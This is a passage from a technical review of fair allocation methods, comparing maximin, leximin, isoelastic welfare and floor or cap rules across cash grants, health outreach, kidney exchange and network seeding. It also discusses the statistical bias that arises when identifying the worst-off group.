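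Targeting by deprivation alone is close to the best policy only near the bottom of the table. At a λ of 0.0075, the planner values a dollar given to one person about 20 times as much as a dollar given to someone whose consumption is higher, but less than double. Haushofer and colleagues conclude that targeting only by deprivation is unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

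A planner needs much less inequality aversion to prefer the poorest half to the highest-gain half when those are the only two options. The working paper put the switch at a λ of 0.010 to 0.012, where a dollar at $503 counts 60 to 130 times as much as a dollar at $911. That looks far too high. The highest-gain half gained 1.64 times as much consumption per grant, so a planner should prefer the poorest half once a dollar there counts more than 1.64 times as much, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.0012. This calculation uses only averages, but the published results also point to a switch at a lower λ than the working paper's. At a λ of 0.015, the working paper placed only 36% of the chosen households in the poorest half, compared with 96% in the published version.

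Households that the programme passed over wouldn't necessarily get a grant if it were repeated. The researchers simulated a second round at a λ of 0.001. Among households in the poorest half, 88% of those that got a grant in the first round would get another, compared with only 11% of those that missed out.

### What the Kenyan results leave out

Haushofer and colleagues warn that targeting the people who would gain most could deepen existing inequalities. Widows and households with few working-age adults gained less, possibly because they had fewer opportunities to use the money. They might need longer or larger support, or a different kind of help. If another programme already supports them, the case for giving cash to those who gain most from it is stronger.

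The study covers one large cash grant in an area with little inequality within villages and no major ethnic or religious divisions, and it follows households for less than three years. Grants also raised spending among neighbours who didn't receive them. The researchers found no reliable sign that some households benefited from this more than others, but they couldn't test well whether some recipients' spending helped their neighbours more. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and was on its board, as the working paper discloses.

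No published reply seems to have challenged the results. The American Economic Review's *Erratum* (2025) restores a missing zero in one table row's label and changes no findings.

Evidence from other anti-poverty programmes is mixed on whether the poorest gain less from aid. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (2019) cites a large trial that gave very poor households coaching and a source of income. The poorest seemed to gain the least in lasting revenue, though the paper suggests that a planner might still put them first on humanitarian grounds. In a cash programme for refugees in Lebanon, different targeting rules selected people from quite different backgrounds, but the programme helped them about equally. Where benefits are this similar, giving priority to the poorest does little to reduce total welfare.

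### Housing and ranking by risk

Homelessness services often rank people by vulnerability and offer housing to those at the top of the list. Like targeting by deprivation, this method is based on how people would do without help. Suppose a flat would reduce one person's risk of returning to the street from 80% to 60%, and another's from 50% to 10%. Ranking by risk gives the flat to the first person, which prevents half as much homelessness as giving it to the second. If the flat reduced the first person's risk to 30% instead, ranking by risk and ranking by benefit would both select that person.

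*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) uses real-world data to compare ranking people by risk with ranking them by expected benefit. Ranking by risk tended to produce more welfare than choosing people at random. Ranking by benefit did better still when the researchers simulated accurate estimates of who would benefit. It kept this advantage when they gave extra weight to helping high-risk people, unless the weight was extreme. However, the advantage is mostly potential, because real datasets often contained too little information to predict who would benefit. This helps explain why services continue to rank by risk.

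### Treatment rules that take inequality into account

A planner can also build inequality aversion into the search for a treatment rule, which uses people's characteristics to decide who gets help. The degree of aversion that researchers consider is often far from maximin. *Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice* (2021), for example, studies how to target subsidies when the welfare of a person with well-being W, measured in money, is

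$$\frac{W^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad 0\le\varepsilon<1$$

When ε is zero, the planner maximises the total objective. As ε approaches one, the planner's choices approach those under proportional fairness, the logarithmic objective. When ε is 0.5, a dollar counts twice as much for one person as for someone four times as well off, and for any ε below one it counts less than four times as much.

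Other rules use a measure of inequality across the whole population. *Locally Robust Policy Learning* (2025) includes one that scores each policy by its average outcome, marked down in proportion to the Gini index, which is zero when everyone has the same and close to one when one person has nearly everything. The best policy by this score treated 87% of people and produced a Gini index of 0.386. A rule designed to weaken the link between parents' and children's outcomes led to a similar Gini index but reduced the average outcome by much more.

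In the same study, maximising the total also reduced the share of inequality due to circumstances people didn't choose, from 44% in the original data to 35%. The people disadvantaged by those circumstances must have included many who gained from treatment.

*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) addresses the concern that a fairness constraint can leave both groups worse off. It considers only rules that can't be improved for one group without harming the other, and picks the fairest of these. This excludes rules that harm one group without helping the other, which exact parity can require.

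### Health calls and monitors

Some programmes have to decide every week whom to help. A health worker may have time to call 60 of 200 mothers, and a mother who misses a call this week may be harder to reach next week. Researchers model such decisions as restless bandits. Each patient has a state, such as engaged or disengaged, which can change with or without contact, but contact changes the odds of moving between states. The planner can contact only a limited number of patients in each round.

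*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) compares three objectives for these programmes. The usual one maximises total reward, the summed value of all patients' states over time. Maximin reward maximises the lowest average reward of any group. Nash welfare maximises the product of the groups' rewards, which is the same as proportional fairness with equal group weights.

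One example has two calls to allocate between two groups. With b calls, the first group's reward is 2b + 1 and the second group's is 4(b + 1).

| Objective | Calls to first group | Calls to second group | First group's reward | Second group's reward | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 0% |
| Nash welfare | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 15% |
| Maximin | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 31% |

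Without any calls, the groups would have had a total reward of 5. The calls add 8 under the total objective and 4 under maximin. Total reward is therefore 31% lower under maximin, but the gain from the programme is halved.

Finding a maximin plan is easier here than in seeding, because a call to one group doesn't affect any other. Killian and colleagues assign calls one at a time, each to the group with the lowest predicted average so far. Within each group, calls go to the patients for whom contact is likely to add the most over time.

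One set of simulations modelled a telephone health programme that could contact 60 of 200 mothers in each of 20 rounds. The mothers belonged to three groups that responded differently to contact, and the reward measured engagement. Compared with the total-maximising method, maximin and Nash welfare reduced efficiency by at most 15% and made the groups' average outcomes two to four times as equal on the Gini index.

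The second model represented a diabetes programme with 300 patients, grouped by age and sex into six groups, and 75 interventions per round. Its reward combined staying in the programme with keeping blood sugar in a healthy range. When blood sugar made up all or half of the reward, maximin and Nash welfare were about as efficient as the total-maximising method, and maximin spread the outcomes more equally. The researchers based this model on public data about diabetes and programme drop-out, but they didn't test the plans on real patients.

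Maximin did worst when the groups with the lowest outcomes hardly responded to help. In an artificial test with 100 people, three groups benefited from interventions and two barely did. With 20 interventions per round, maximin made outcomes much more equal with almost no loss of total welfare. With 33, the loss was larger because many of the extra interventions went to the two unresponsive groups. In most of the seeding experiments, by contrast, a larger budget reduced the loss. Nash welfare, after a correction for group size, directed the extra interventions to groups that benefited and stayed efficient. A planner with a growing budget should therefore check whether the group with the lowest outcomes is still improving.

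### Hard-to-match patients in kidney exchange

A kidney exchange lets two patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors if each donor's kidney suits the other patient. Some patients have antibodies that react to most donors' tissue, so few swaps can include them. An exchange that maximises the number of transplants doesn't favour those swaps, but a maximin exchange might give these patients priority until their transplant rate catches up with everyone else's.

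If the exchange allows only two-way swaps, this priority never reduces the number of transplants. Suppose a hard-to-match patient, H, can swap only with A. A can also swap with B, and B with C. The exchange could match A with B, but matching H with A and B with C helps four patients instead of two. If C weren't there, H would take B's place and the number of transplants would stay at two. In general, the exchange can start with any set of swaps that includes the priority patients. If a larger number of transplants is possible, it can rearrange partners to add patients without dropping anyone.

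Giving hard-to-match patients priority can greatly reduce the number of transplants when longer exchanges are possible. Suppose A, B and C can't swap in pairs but can exchange in a ring of three transplants, where A's donor gives to B, B's to C and C's to A. If H can still swap only with A, putting H first leaves two transplants, a loss of 33%. The loss can be larger when someone donates a kidney without needing one for a relative or friend. That kidney can start a chain, in which each recipient's donor gives to the next patient. If the chain could reach ten transplants, giving the kidney instead to a hard-to-match patient whose own donor suits nobody else would leave only one, a loss of 90%.

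Every transplant counts equally in these figures. If the exchange instead counted the years of life each transplant adds, even a two-way swap could lower the total, because H might gain fewer years than B.

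## Errors in identifying the worst-off group

A planner usually has to estimate group outcome rates, either from a survey after one round of a programme or from a simulation before it. Suppose a programme serves 120 people, and its survey wrongly records two of them as not having heard the message. This lowers the total by only two people, but if both belong to a group of ten, it lowers that group's rate by 20 percentage points. Under maximin, this could make the group look worst off and bring it the whole of the next budget.

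### Why the lowest measured rate is too low

Take the groups of 80 and 40 again, and suppose that everyone in both has a 20% chance of hearing. Even a perfect survey will rarely find exactly 20% in each group, because who hears is partly luck. If people's outcomes are independent, the standard error (the typical size of this chance variation) is 4.5 percentage points in the larger group and 6.3 in the smaller one. A planner who looks for the lower rate tends to pick the unluckier group. If σ_A and σ_B are the standard errors and both groups have the same true rate u, the average of the lower measured rate is about

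$$u-\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{2\pi}}=0.20-\sqrt{\frac{0.002+0.004}{2\pi}}\approx 0.17$$

The bias grows with the number of groups, because more groups mean more chances for one of them to be very unlucky. It also grows as the groups get smaller, because luck then moves each rate further. Dividing the same 120 people more finely has both effects:

| Groups, all with a true rate of 20% | Average of the lowest measured rate |
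|---|---|
| 80 and 40 | 17% |
| Four groups of 30 | 13% |
| 12 groups of 10 | 3% |

With 12 groups, there is a 74% chance that at least one has a measured rate of zero. If the planner spends the next budget on that group and achieves nothing, the group's measured rate will still average 20% in the next survey, so the programme will appear to have worked.

People in a cascade hear from each other, so their outcomes are correlated, which makes the bias larger. Suppose the 120 people belong to circles of four friends, and in each circle either everyone hears the message or nobody does. The group of 80 then provides only as much information as 20 independent people would, and the lower of the two measured rates averages 14% instead of 17%. Chowdhary and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each message reaches everyone in one group and nobody in the other, and either group is equally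 likely to be reached. Both groups have an expected rate of 50%, but the lowest measured rate after any one message is zero. Positive correlation between groups can reduce the bias, because when a lucky round raises both groups' rates together, luck has less effect on which comes last.

### Better estimates of group rates

Before acting on a gap, a planner can check how much the groups really differ. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem for predictive models whose accuracy varies between groups. They show that the variance of the measured rates exceeds the true variance, on average, by the mean of the squared standard errors. With K groups, the planner can therefore subtract that amount:

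$$\text{true variance}\approx\text{measured variance}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_c\sigma_c^2$$

For the 12 groups of ten, chance alone produces a variance of 0.016, or a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, even if the groups don't truly differ.

Lum and colleagues also found that the bootstrap, a common way to measure uncertainty by resampling the data, can make the problem worse. In simulations with 100 equally well-served groups, its 95% intervals never contained the true variance between groups. Resampling adds chance variation to what is already in the data, and after correcting for both, the intervals contained the true variance over 99% of the time. On a standard income dataset, the uncorrected intervals indicated that a model recognised high earners at different rates across races and age groups, but the corrected intervals were consistent with no difference.

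Pooling uses the same information to improve each group's estimate. The planner takes a weighted average of the group's own rate and the overall rate, giving the group's own rate a weight of

$$w_c=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_c^2}$$

where τ² is the true variance between groups. Suppose the overall rate is 20% and true rates typically differ from it by five points. A group of ten with a measured rate of zero gets a weight of 0.14 and a pooled estimate of 17%. A group of 80 with a measured rate of 10% gets a weight of 0.56 and a pooled estimate of 14%, so it replaces the small group as the likely worst-off. *SureMap* (2024), which is about estimating many group averages at once, notes that a biased estimator can still do well on small samples because it varies much less. However, pooling can hide a small group that really has been cut off. A planner who sees a zero should first find out whether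 any seed has a route to that group.

A simpler way to reduce these errors is to set a minimum group size. If the rate being measured is 20%, a standard error of five percentage points requires 64 people with independent outcomes, or 256 people in circles of four whose members all share the same outcome. Lum and colleagues warn that leaving small groups out of the analysis could marginalise them further, so it is usually better to merge them with similar groups.

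The planner can use confidence bounds to tell when the data don't justify moving seeds. For the groups of 80 and 40, the standard error of the difference is 7.7 points, so a measured gap of less than about 15 points is consistent with no true gap at the usual 95% level. But the planner shouldn't rank groups by the lower ends of their intervals, because small groups have wider intervals and would look worst-off even when their rates were the same as everyone else's.

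Mistakes about who belongs to each group cause further errors. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) examines programmes that estimate people's group membership instead of asking them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one common method scored 0.61 and 0.77 for the two smallest groups and above 0.9 for all the others. Mislabelling usually makes a small group look more like the rest. If the small group's true rate is 5%, and a quarter of the people recorded as members belong to a group with a rate of 25%, its measured rate will be about 10%.

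### Testing a plan on separate data

Choosing among plans creates a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose 20 seed sets would all give a lowest rate of 20%, and the planner estimates each one's lowest rate with a standard error of two points. The highest of 20 independent estimates will average nearly 24%, so the chosen plan will probably do worse than its estimate.

New data can correct both biases. The planner can use one round of the programme to identify the worst-off group and another to measure its rate. In the example with groups of 80 and 40, the second measurement averages 20%, which is the correct rate. Randomly splitting the people from a single round into two halves isn't enough when people pass messages to each other, because a lucky cascade raises the measured rate in both halves.

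Some statistical corrections avoid the need for a second round, but they have drawbacks. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), they will probably make estimates more variable, and some may be too conservative. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) analyses a correction for subgroups that researchers find by searching trial data. The correction removes most of the bias, but the remaining error can be about as large as the standard error.

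New data also don't help if a faulty model is used to evaluate the decisions. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a programme for assigning refugees to cities in which no assignment could raise employment above the level under random assignment. The standard method still estimated gains of about 60%. Fitting one model to choose the assignments and another, on separate data, to evaluate them doesn't reliably solve this, because both models can make the same systematic mistakes. Of the 55 papers on data-driven decisions they found in *Management Science*, 53 relied on a model to evaluate decisions.

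If an earlier trial allocated aid at random, the planner can evaluate a new rule without relying on a model. Suppose each household had an even chance of a grant. The planner looks only at households whose random assignment matches what the rule would have given them. The resulting estimate is unbiased if the rule was designed without data from those households, but it uses only about half the sample. For a group of 40, that increases the standard error from 6.3 points to about nine.

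### When the model of the network is wrong

Simulating a seeding plan more times reduces chance error, but it doesn't correct a wrong map of who knows whom. If a planner surveys a random 20% of people about their contacts, on average only 36% of ties will involve anyone surveyed. A group whose ties are missing from the map looks isolated, so maximin can send seeds to the wrong group. Before the HIV-prevention trial described below, researchers hoped to use Facebook to map the ties between young people experiencing homelessness. Some of the young people didn't use it, and many who did weren't connected there to their actual contacts. A maximin planner using that map might have sent extra seeds to whichever group used Facebook least.

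The passing probability can also change which group is worst off. Suppose two groups of 100 have one seed each. In the first group, the seed has 20 friends and there are no other ties. In the second, the seed has ten friends, and each of the other 89 people knows exactly one of those ten. If messages pass with probability 0.05, the first group's rate is 2.0% and the second's is 1.7%. At 0.3, the first group's rate is 7% and the second's is 12%, because the message often travels a second step. The worst-off group changes at a probability of about 0.11, and planners seldom know the value that precisely.

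The trial's researchers had no data from which to estimate this probability, so they looked for seeds that would do well at any value from zero to one. For each value, they divided a seed set's total reach by the best achievable at that value, then maximised the lowest of these ratios. This applies maximin to the possible values of the probability rather than to groups. It protects total reach against a wrong guess about the probability, but a group can still get nothing.

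### Peer leaders who don't take part

*Exploring Algorithmic Fairness in Robust Graph Covering Problems* (Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues, 2020) applies maximin to a programme that trains young people experiencing homelessness to notice warning signs of suicide among their friends. Some of the trained monitors drop out, and a person counts as covered if at least one friend is a monitor who remains available. The planner chooses a fixed number of monitors, knows the maximum number who could drop out, and prepares for the worst combination of dropouts. The algorithm looks for the largest share of every group that it can keep covered whichever monitors drop out, up to that maximum. It then maximises total coverage while keeping every group at or above that share.

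Small groups are hard to protect when monitors can fail. If any three monitors can fail, a group whose members have only three monitors among their friends has no guaranteed coverage, because those three could be the ones that fail.

They tested the method on five networks from drop-in centres in Los Angeles, with a third of the young people as monitors and up to 10% of the monitors failing. The table compares the method with an algorithm that ignored groups. "Other" combines racial groups that each made up less than 10% of a network.

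| Network size | Worst-off group without maximin | Worst-off group with maximin | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | Black, 36% | Black, 45% | 3.3% |
| 117 | Hispanic, 42% | Hispanic, 50% | 1.0% |
| 118 | Hispanic, 33% | Hispanic, 44% | 4.2% |
| 165 | Other, 28% | Hispanic, 42% | 2.6% |
| 182 | White, 44% | White, 56% | 3.4% |

Because the groups are small, these percentages can exaggerate the change. The smallest network had about ten Black members, so the rise from 36% to 45% means roughly one more person. In the network of 165, guaranteed coverage rose from 28% to 64% in the "Other" group, or about five more people. It fell from 69% to 42% among Hispanic members, or about ten fewer people, and they became the worst-off group.

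When no monitors could fail, Rahmattalabi and colleagues could compute the highest possible total coverage. Maximin raised the lowest coverage by 17 points on average and lost 0.3% of that total. With up to five failures, maximin raised the lowest coverage by ten points and lost 4.0% compared with a greedy algorithm. The true loss may be larger, because the greedy algorithm may not reach the highest possible total.

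This work seems to have little direct follow-up. *Fair Influence Maximization*, which has the same lead author, replaced strict maximin with an adjustable welfare function, but its model assumes that every chosen person takes part.

### The HIV-prevention trial

*Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention* shows how these problems arise in practice. After pilot tests, the researchers expected only half of the invited young people to attend training, far fewer than a plan for 10% failures would assume. Their system, CHANGE, therefore invited people in several rounds, taking account of who had already come. Peer leaders were more reliable once trained, and all of them attended at least one later check-in. CHANGE also surveyed only about 20% of participants about their ties. It chose half of this sample at random and the other half from the contacts that the first half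 named, which tends to find well-connected people. Sampling this way saves work but could leave a poorly connected group with even fewer recorded ties.

The trial's 713 participants came from three drop-in centres. Each centre tested CHANGE, the most-ties method and no intervention at least six months apart, with different young people each time. In the CHANGE and most-ties arms, about 15% of participants became peer leaders, who had a half-day of training and then three months to spread the message.

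The table shows the odds that a participant reported each behaviour in the previous month, relative to the arm with no intervention. The researchers adjusted for demographics and earlier behaviour, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Behaviour | CHANGE | Most ties |
|---|---|---|
| Anal sex without a condom | 0.69 (0.49 to 0.98) | 0.80 (0.55 to 1.17) |
| Vaginal sex without a condom | 0.78 (0.57 to 1.04) | 0.88 (0.62 to 1.23) |

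Only the first result for CHANGE is statistically significant at the 5% level. Most of the improvement in the CHANGE arm came within a month, which matters because most young people leave a centre within about six months. But the intervals for the two methods overlap widely, so the trial is better evidence that CHANGE works than that it beats choosing the most popular people. Each method had only three deployments, and a quarter of participants missed both follow-up surveys. Those who missed surveys had not reported significantly different risk behaviour from the others at the start.

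The trial can't show whether the worst-off group benefited. CHANGE maximised total reach, and the researchers adjusted the overall results for race, gender and sexual orientation but didn't report outcomes for each group. A breakdown would have been imprecise anyway. If the arms were equally large, a group making up 10% of participants would have had about 18 people per arm with any follow-up data. For a behaviour that half of them reported, the standard error in each arm would be about 12 percentage points.

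### Better prediction or a larger budget

A programme that often misses the worst-off can improve its predictions or serve more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two options by how much each raises the share of the worst-off that the programme finds. It divides the gain from one more percentage point of capacity by the gain from one more point of R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a predictor explains. If the ratio is 2, adding capacity is the better purchase unless a point of capacity costs more than twice as much as a point of R².

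In one mathematical model, better prediction helps most when the predictor explains almost nothing. It becomes valuable again when the predictor is nearly perfect and the programme has just enough places for everyone in need. When R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, adding a point of capacity helps the programme reach at least as many of the worst-off as adding a point of R², provided the programme has no more places than there are people in need and those people make up between 3% and 50% of the population.

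Results were similar in records of about 275,000 German jobseekers. The model predicted how long each person would stay unemployed, with an R² of 0.15. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year. Selecting the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells found 28% of these long spells, and selecting 25% found 56%. To find three quarters of them, the employment service would have to select about 40% of jobseekers. A one-page decision tree found 1% to 8% fewer cases than the full model, so a small increase in capacity could make up the difference.

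This measure counts everyone below the threshold equally, whereas maximin also depends on who is furthest below it. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that matters, using data on 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a programme that could spend money on $100 grants or on $13 surveys to find poor households. The programme started with survey data on 20% of households and grants for 5%. This balance was already cost-effective when measured by the number of poor households reached. But under a welfare function in which a dollar counts eight times as much for a household with half the consumption, the programme could do better by moving money from grants to surveys. Leximin over final levels is the extreme version of this preference, so a planner who adopts it has more reason to pay for accurate data.

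Predicting individual outcomes isn't always necessary. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes an earlier model in which targeting individuals beats targeting whole units, such as neighbourhoods, only if the units are fairly equal and the budget is high.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can first simulate how often chance alone would produce a rate as low as the lowest one measured if every group had the same true rate. For two groups of 80 and 40 people with a shared rate of 20%, the lowest measured rate falls below 10% about 3% of the time if outcomes are independent. If information reaches people in circles of four, so that either all four hear or none do, this happens 17% of the time. The same survey result is then much weaker evidence that a group is being missed.

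Missing answers need a similar check. Suppose 30 of the 40 people in a group answer the survey, and six of them have heard the message. The measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could be from 15% to 40%, depending on the ten who didn't answer. If other groups' rates fall inside that range, the survey doesn't show which group is worst off.

The remaining checks require the programme to keep records by group of whom it invited, who took part and who heard the message.

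| Check | Result that would signal failure |
|---|---|
| Measure the group again in a round that played no part in identifying it as worst off | Its rate returns to the average without any extra help |
| Rerun the plan with other passing probabilities and with some ties removed | A different group comes last, with a rate well below the reported minimum |
| Cancel some seeds at random, at the drop-out rate seen in practice | One group's rate often falls to near zero |
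| Compare each group's predicted rate with its measured rate | The prediction was much too high for the group the plan was meant to help |
| Compare attendance across groups | The worst-off group receives many invitations but few of its members take part |
| Compare the plan's lowest rate with that of the total-maximising plan, using new data | Maximin reduces the total without raising the minimum |

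## Choosing a compromise between the minimum and the total

In the 12-seed example, a planner can inform 48 people, none of them in B, or follow maximin and inform 24 people, 20% of each group. Seven other splits of the seeds are between these two plans. Each seed moved from A to B raises B's rate by 2.5 percentage points and lowers the total number informed by three, or 1.2 people per percentage point. To decide how many seeds to move, the planner can set an inequality-aversion parameter, a guaranteed minimum rate for each group or a cap on the reduction in the total.

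### The isoelastic welfare function

*Fair Influence Maximization* combines the group outcome rates with a function that economists call isoelastic:

$$\max_{|S|\le k}\ \sum_c n_c\,\frac{u_c(S)^{\alpha}}{\alpha},\qquad \alpha<1,\ \alpha\neq 0$$

When α is zero, log u_c replaces the fraction, which gives proportional fairness with size weights. As α approaches 1, the function approaches the total objective, and as α becomes very negative, it approaches leximin.

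One more informed person in group c adds u_c^(α−1) to the sum. If one group's rate is half another's, a person in it therefore counts 2^(1−α) times as much. In the 12-seed example, a seed informs four people in A or one in B, so the planner has no reason to move a seed once

$$4\,u_A^{\alpha-1}=u_B^{\alpha-1}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{u_B}{u_A}=4^{-1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With α at −1, for instance, B's rate is half of A's, and six seeds in each group achieve that.

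| α | Weight of a person in a group with half the rate | A's rate | B's rate | People informed | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (total) | 1 | 60% | 0% | 48 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 53% | 3% | 44 | 8% |
| 0 | 2 | 40% | 10% | 36 | 25% |
| −1 | 4 | 30% | 15% | 30 | 37.5% |
| −3 | 16 | 25% | 18% | about 27 | 44% |
| Leximin limit | unlimited | 20% | 20% | 24 | 50% |

The rows for 0.5 and −3 involve fractions of a seed. With whole seeds, the planner would put 11 seeds in A for 0.5, informing 45 people, and 5 seeds in A for −3, informing 27.

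Proportional fairness with equal group weights gives the same split as α = −1, so a value of α means little without the group weights. Papers also number the scale differently. Du and colleagues use 1 − α as their parameter, so the logarithmic case, α = 0, is 1 on their scale.

Their simulations with two groups of 500 show how the loss in total welfare can rise along the scale. The lowest group averages below are calculated from the totals and gaps they report.

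| Objective | Lowest group's average score | Total score | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.20 | 1,311 | 0% |
| α = 0.5 | 0.42 | 1,211 | 8% |
| α = 0 | 0.60 | 1,065 | 19% |
| Maximin | 0.84 | 850 | 35% |

Moving from the total objective to α = 0.5 lowered the total score by about 45 points for each 0.1 added to the lowest average. The loss per 0.1 was about 80 points between α = 0.5 and α = 0, and nearly 90 between α = 0 and maximin. The algorithms may explain part of this increase, because the method for α = 0.5 could pick any seeds, while the methods for α = 0 and maximin only chose how many of the best-connected people to take from each group.

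When α is positive, a plan that leaves a group with nothing can still have the best score, but when α is zero or negative, any plan that gives every group something scores higher. In the network where Xavier is a group of one and the planner has one seed, a planner using α = 0.5 seeds the popular person and reaches 101 people. With α = 0, the planner has to seed Yasmin and loses 98.9% of the total, just as under maximin.

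### Why greedy selection works again

Each group's rate has diminishing returns. For any α below 1, the function rises with the rate but flattens, so applying it preserves the diminishing returns, as does adding the results across groups. The objective is therefore submodular, unlike the minimum, which lets a planner choose seeds one at a time.

The usual greedy guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63% of the best possible score, applies to the welfare score, and it allows larger losses in the groups' rates as α falls. Multiplying every group's rate by 0.4 leaves 63% of the score if α is 0.5, and multiplying every rate by 0.01 leaves the same share if α is 0.1. When α is zero or negative, the guarantee doesn't apply, because the score with no seeds is minus infinity. Greedy selection can also be unable to rank the candidates, because they all tie as long as some group would stay at zero whichever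 one is added. Adding a small constant to each rate, such as 0.001, breaks the tie.

*Scalable Fair Influence Maximization* (Rui, Wang and colleagues) made the method practical on networks larger than a few hundred people, but only for α between 0 and 1. Its algorithm, FIMM, uses the same backward tracing as the method that makes one list of seeds per group. FIMM also corrects a bias in simulated scores. If two simulations put a group's rate at 10% and 30%, the average of the square roots is 0.43, while the square root of the average rate (20%) is 0.45. Without this correction, the planner would underrate groups whose rates are hard to estimate.

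### The principles that maximin breaks

*Fair Influence Maximization* derives the isoelastic function from principles for ranking plans, and tests other fairness rules against the same list:

1. Monotonicity: a plan is better if it raises some group's rate and lowers none.
2. Symmetry: it makes no difference which person has which outcome.
3. Independence: people who fare the same under two plans don't affect the choice between them.
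4. Affine invariance: changing the unit or the zero point of everyone's outcome doesn't change the ranking.
5. Influence transfer: moving a seed improves a plan if, counting up from the worst-off group, the people gained always at least match the people lost. The order of the groups must stay the same.
6. Gap reduction: if two plans differ by one seed, the one with the smaller gap between the best-off and worst-off groups is better, provided its total is at least as high.

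The isoelastic functions with α below 1 are the paper's candidates for meeting the first five. They don't fully meet the fourth as written, because moving the zero point can change their ranking. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) requires only independence of scale, which these functions satisfy. For example, two equal groups might have rates of 10% and 40% under one plan, and 20% and 21% under another. Proportional fairness ranks the second plan higher. If ten percentage points more of each group already know the message, the rates become 20% and 50% under the first plan and 30% and 31% under the second, and the first ranks higher. A planner who uses α must therefore still decide whether to compare levels or gains.

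No function that meets the first five principles always meets the sixth. The proof uses three groups of 100 people and a seed with two possible placements. One placement informs ten people in the middle group, while the other informs four in the worst-off group and six in the best-off.

| Plan | Worst-off | Middle | Best-off | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed in the middle group | 30% | 70% | 80% | 180 | 50 points |
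| Seed between the other two groups | 34% | 60% | 86% | 180 | 52 points |

Every isoelastic function with α below 1 ranks the second plan above the first, even though the second plan has a wider gap and no higher total. The conflict arises only when there are ties between groups. The paper proves that without such ties, the first five principles imply the sixth.

Maximin breaks the third, fifth and sixth principles. Breaking independence matters when no plan can help some group, as with the unreachable clusters among the political blogs. Breaking influence transfer matters because it can leave a better plan tied with a worse one. In three groups of equal size, rates of 20%, 40% and 60% get the same score as 20%, 20% and 80%, and the totals are also equal, so comparing totals can't break the tie. Leximin fixes both faults, so they are reasons to refine maximin rather than abandon priority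 for the worst-off.

Violating gap reduction is harder to call a fault. In the example above, the gap widens, but four more people in the worst-off group are informed. Only someone who objects to the gap itself has a reason to reject that outcome. Of the rules the paper tests, only exact parity always satisfies gap reduction, and it can require a planner to waste seeds.

Maximin passes the first principle in this test only because the paper breaks ties by the total.

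### A floor for every group

A floor is easier to explain than α. The planner picks a rate that every group must reach, then maximises the total among the plans that meet it. For any floor f up to 20% in the 12-seed example, the best plan gives B exactly that rate and informs 48 − 120f people. That is 42 people with a floor of 5%, 36 with 10% and 30 with 15%. No plan can meet a floor of 25%, so the planner first needs to estimate the best possible minimum. A maximin algorithm such as Spaeh and Miyauchi's is still useful for that.

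*Balancing Utility and Fairness in Submodular Maximization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) sets the floor at a fraction τ of the highest achievable minimum, so that the floor can always be met. In its small example, a planner picks two of four options to serve 12 people, nine in one group and three in the other.

| Floor, as a share of the best minimum | People served | Lowest group rate |
|---|---|---|
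| None | 9 | 0% |
| Above 0%, up to 60% | 8 | 33% |
| Above 60% | 7 | 56% |

Even the lowest floor reduces the total by one person and guarantees that a third of each group benefits. Raising τ from 10% to 60% does not change the plan, but raising it from 60% to 61% does. A planner who sees only τ could therefore spend a long time debating values that produce the same plan.

A floor doesn't limit what the other groups lose. Wang and colleagues prove that even a tiny τ can force a planner to give up nearly all of the total. The same thing happens in the Xavier network, where any achievable floor above zero rules out choosing the popular person.

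Two algorithms can be used to meet the floor while raising the total. The first adds seeds greedily until every group reaches the floor, then uses any remaining seeds to raise the total. It can reach the floor in a way that leaves the total lower than necessary. In the example with four options, at τ = 50%, it may serve five people when eight was possible. The second, based on Saturate, works towards the floor and a target total at the same time, but its guarantee allows for more seeds than the budget. With two groups and an error setting of 0.1, it allows about three times the budgeted number.

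A planner can also use a lottery to meet each group's floor. *Beyond Submodularity* (2023) draws the selected set at random and applies the floors to the groups' expected benefits. If each group's benefit is a sum over the people selected, as when the planner counts how many of its members become seeds, the paper's algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best total.

Whatever rule sets the limit, some slack is worth having. On the Pokec network, Du and colleagues found that exactly equal average outcomes would limit the total to 91.4% of what the best-connected seeds could achieve with the same shares of seeds. Their nearly equal plan, described earlier, kept more than 99%. The difference arises because, with those group sizes, the two averages can be exactly equal only at multiples of 0.1.

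### A cap on the loss

With a cap, the planner decides what share of the best total the programme may lose, then raises the lowest rate as far as that allows. This reverses the floor, which sets a minimum rate first and then maximises the total. In the 12-seed example, a cap of L lets the total fall by 48L people and gives B a rate of 0.4L. B's rate is therefore 4% with a cap of 10%, and 10% with a cap of 25%.

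Small caps are less precise when seeds can't be split. The 10% cap allows 1.6 seeds in B, so the planner must stop at one, which gives B 2.5%. A lottery that puts two seeds in B with probability 0.6 and one seed otherwise gives B 4% on average, with an average loss of 10%. If the cap applies to every draw, the planner can't use this lottery, because putting two seeds in B loses 12.5%.

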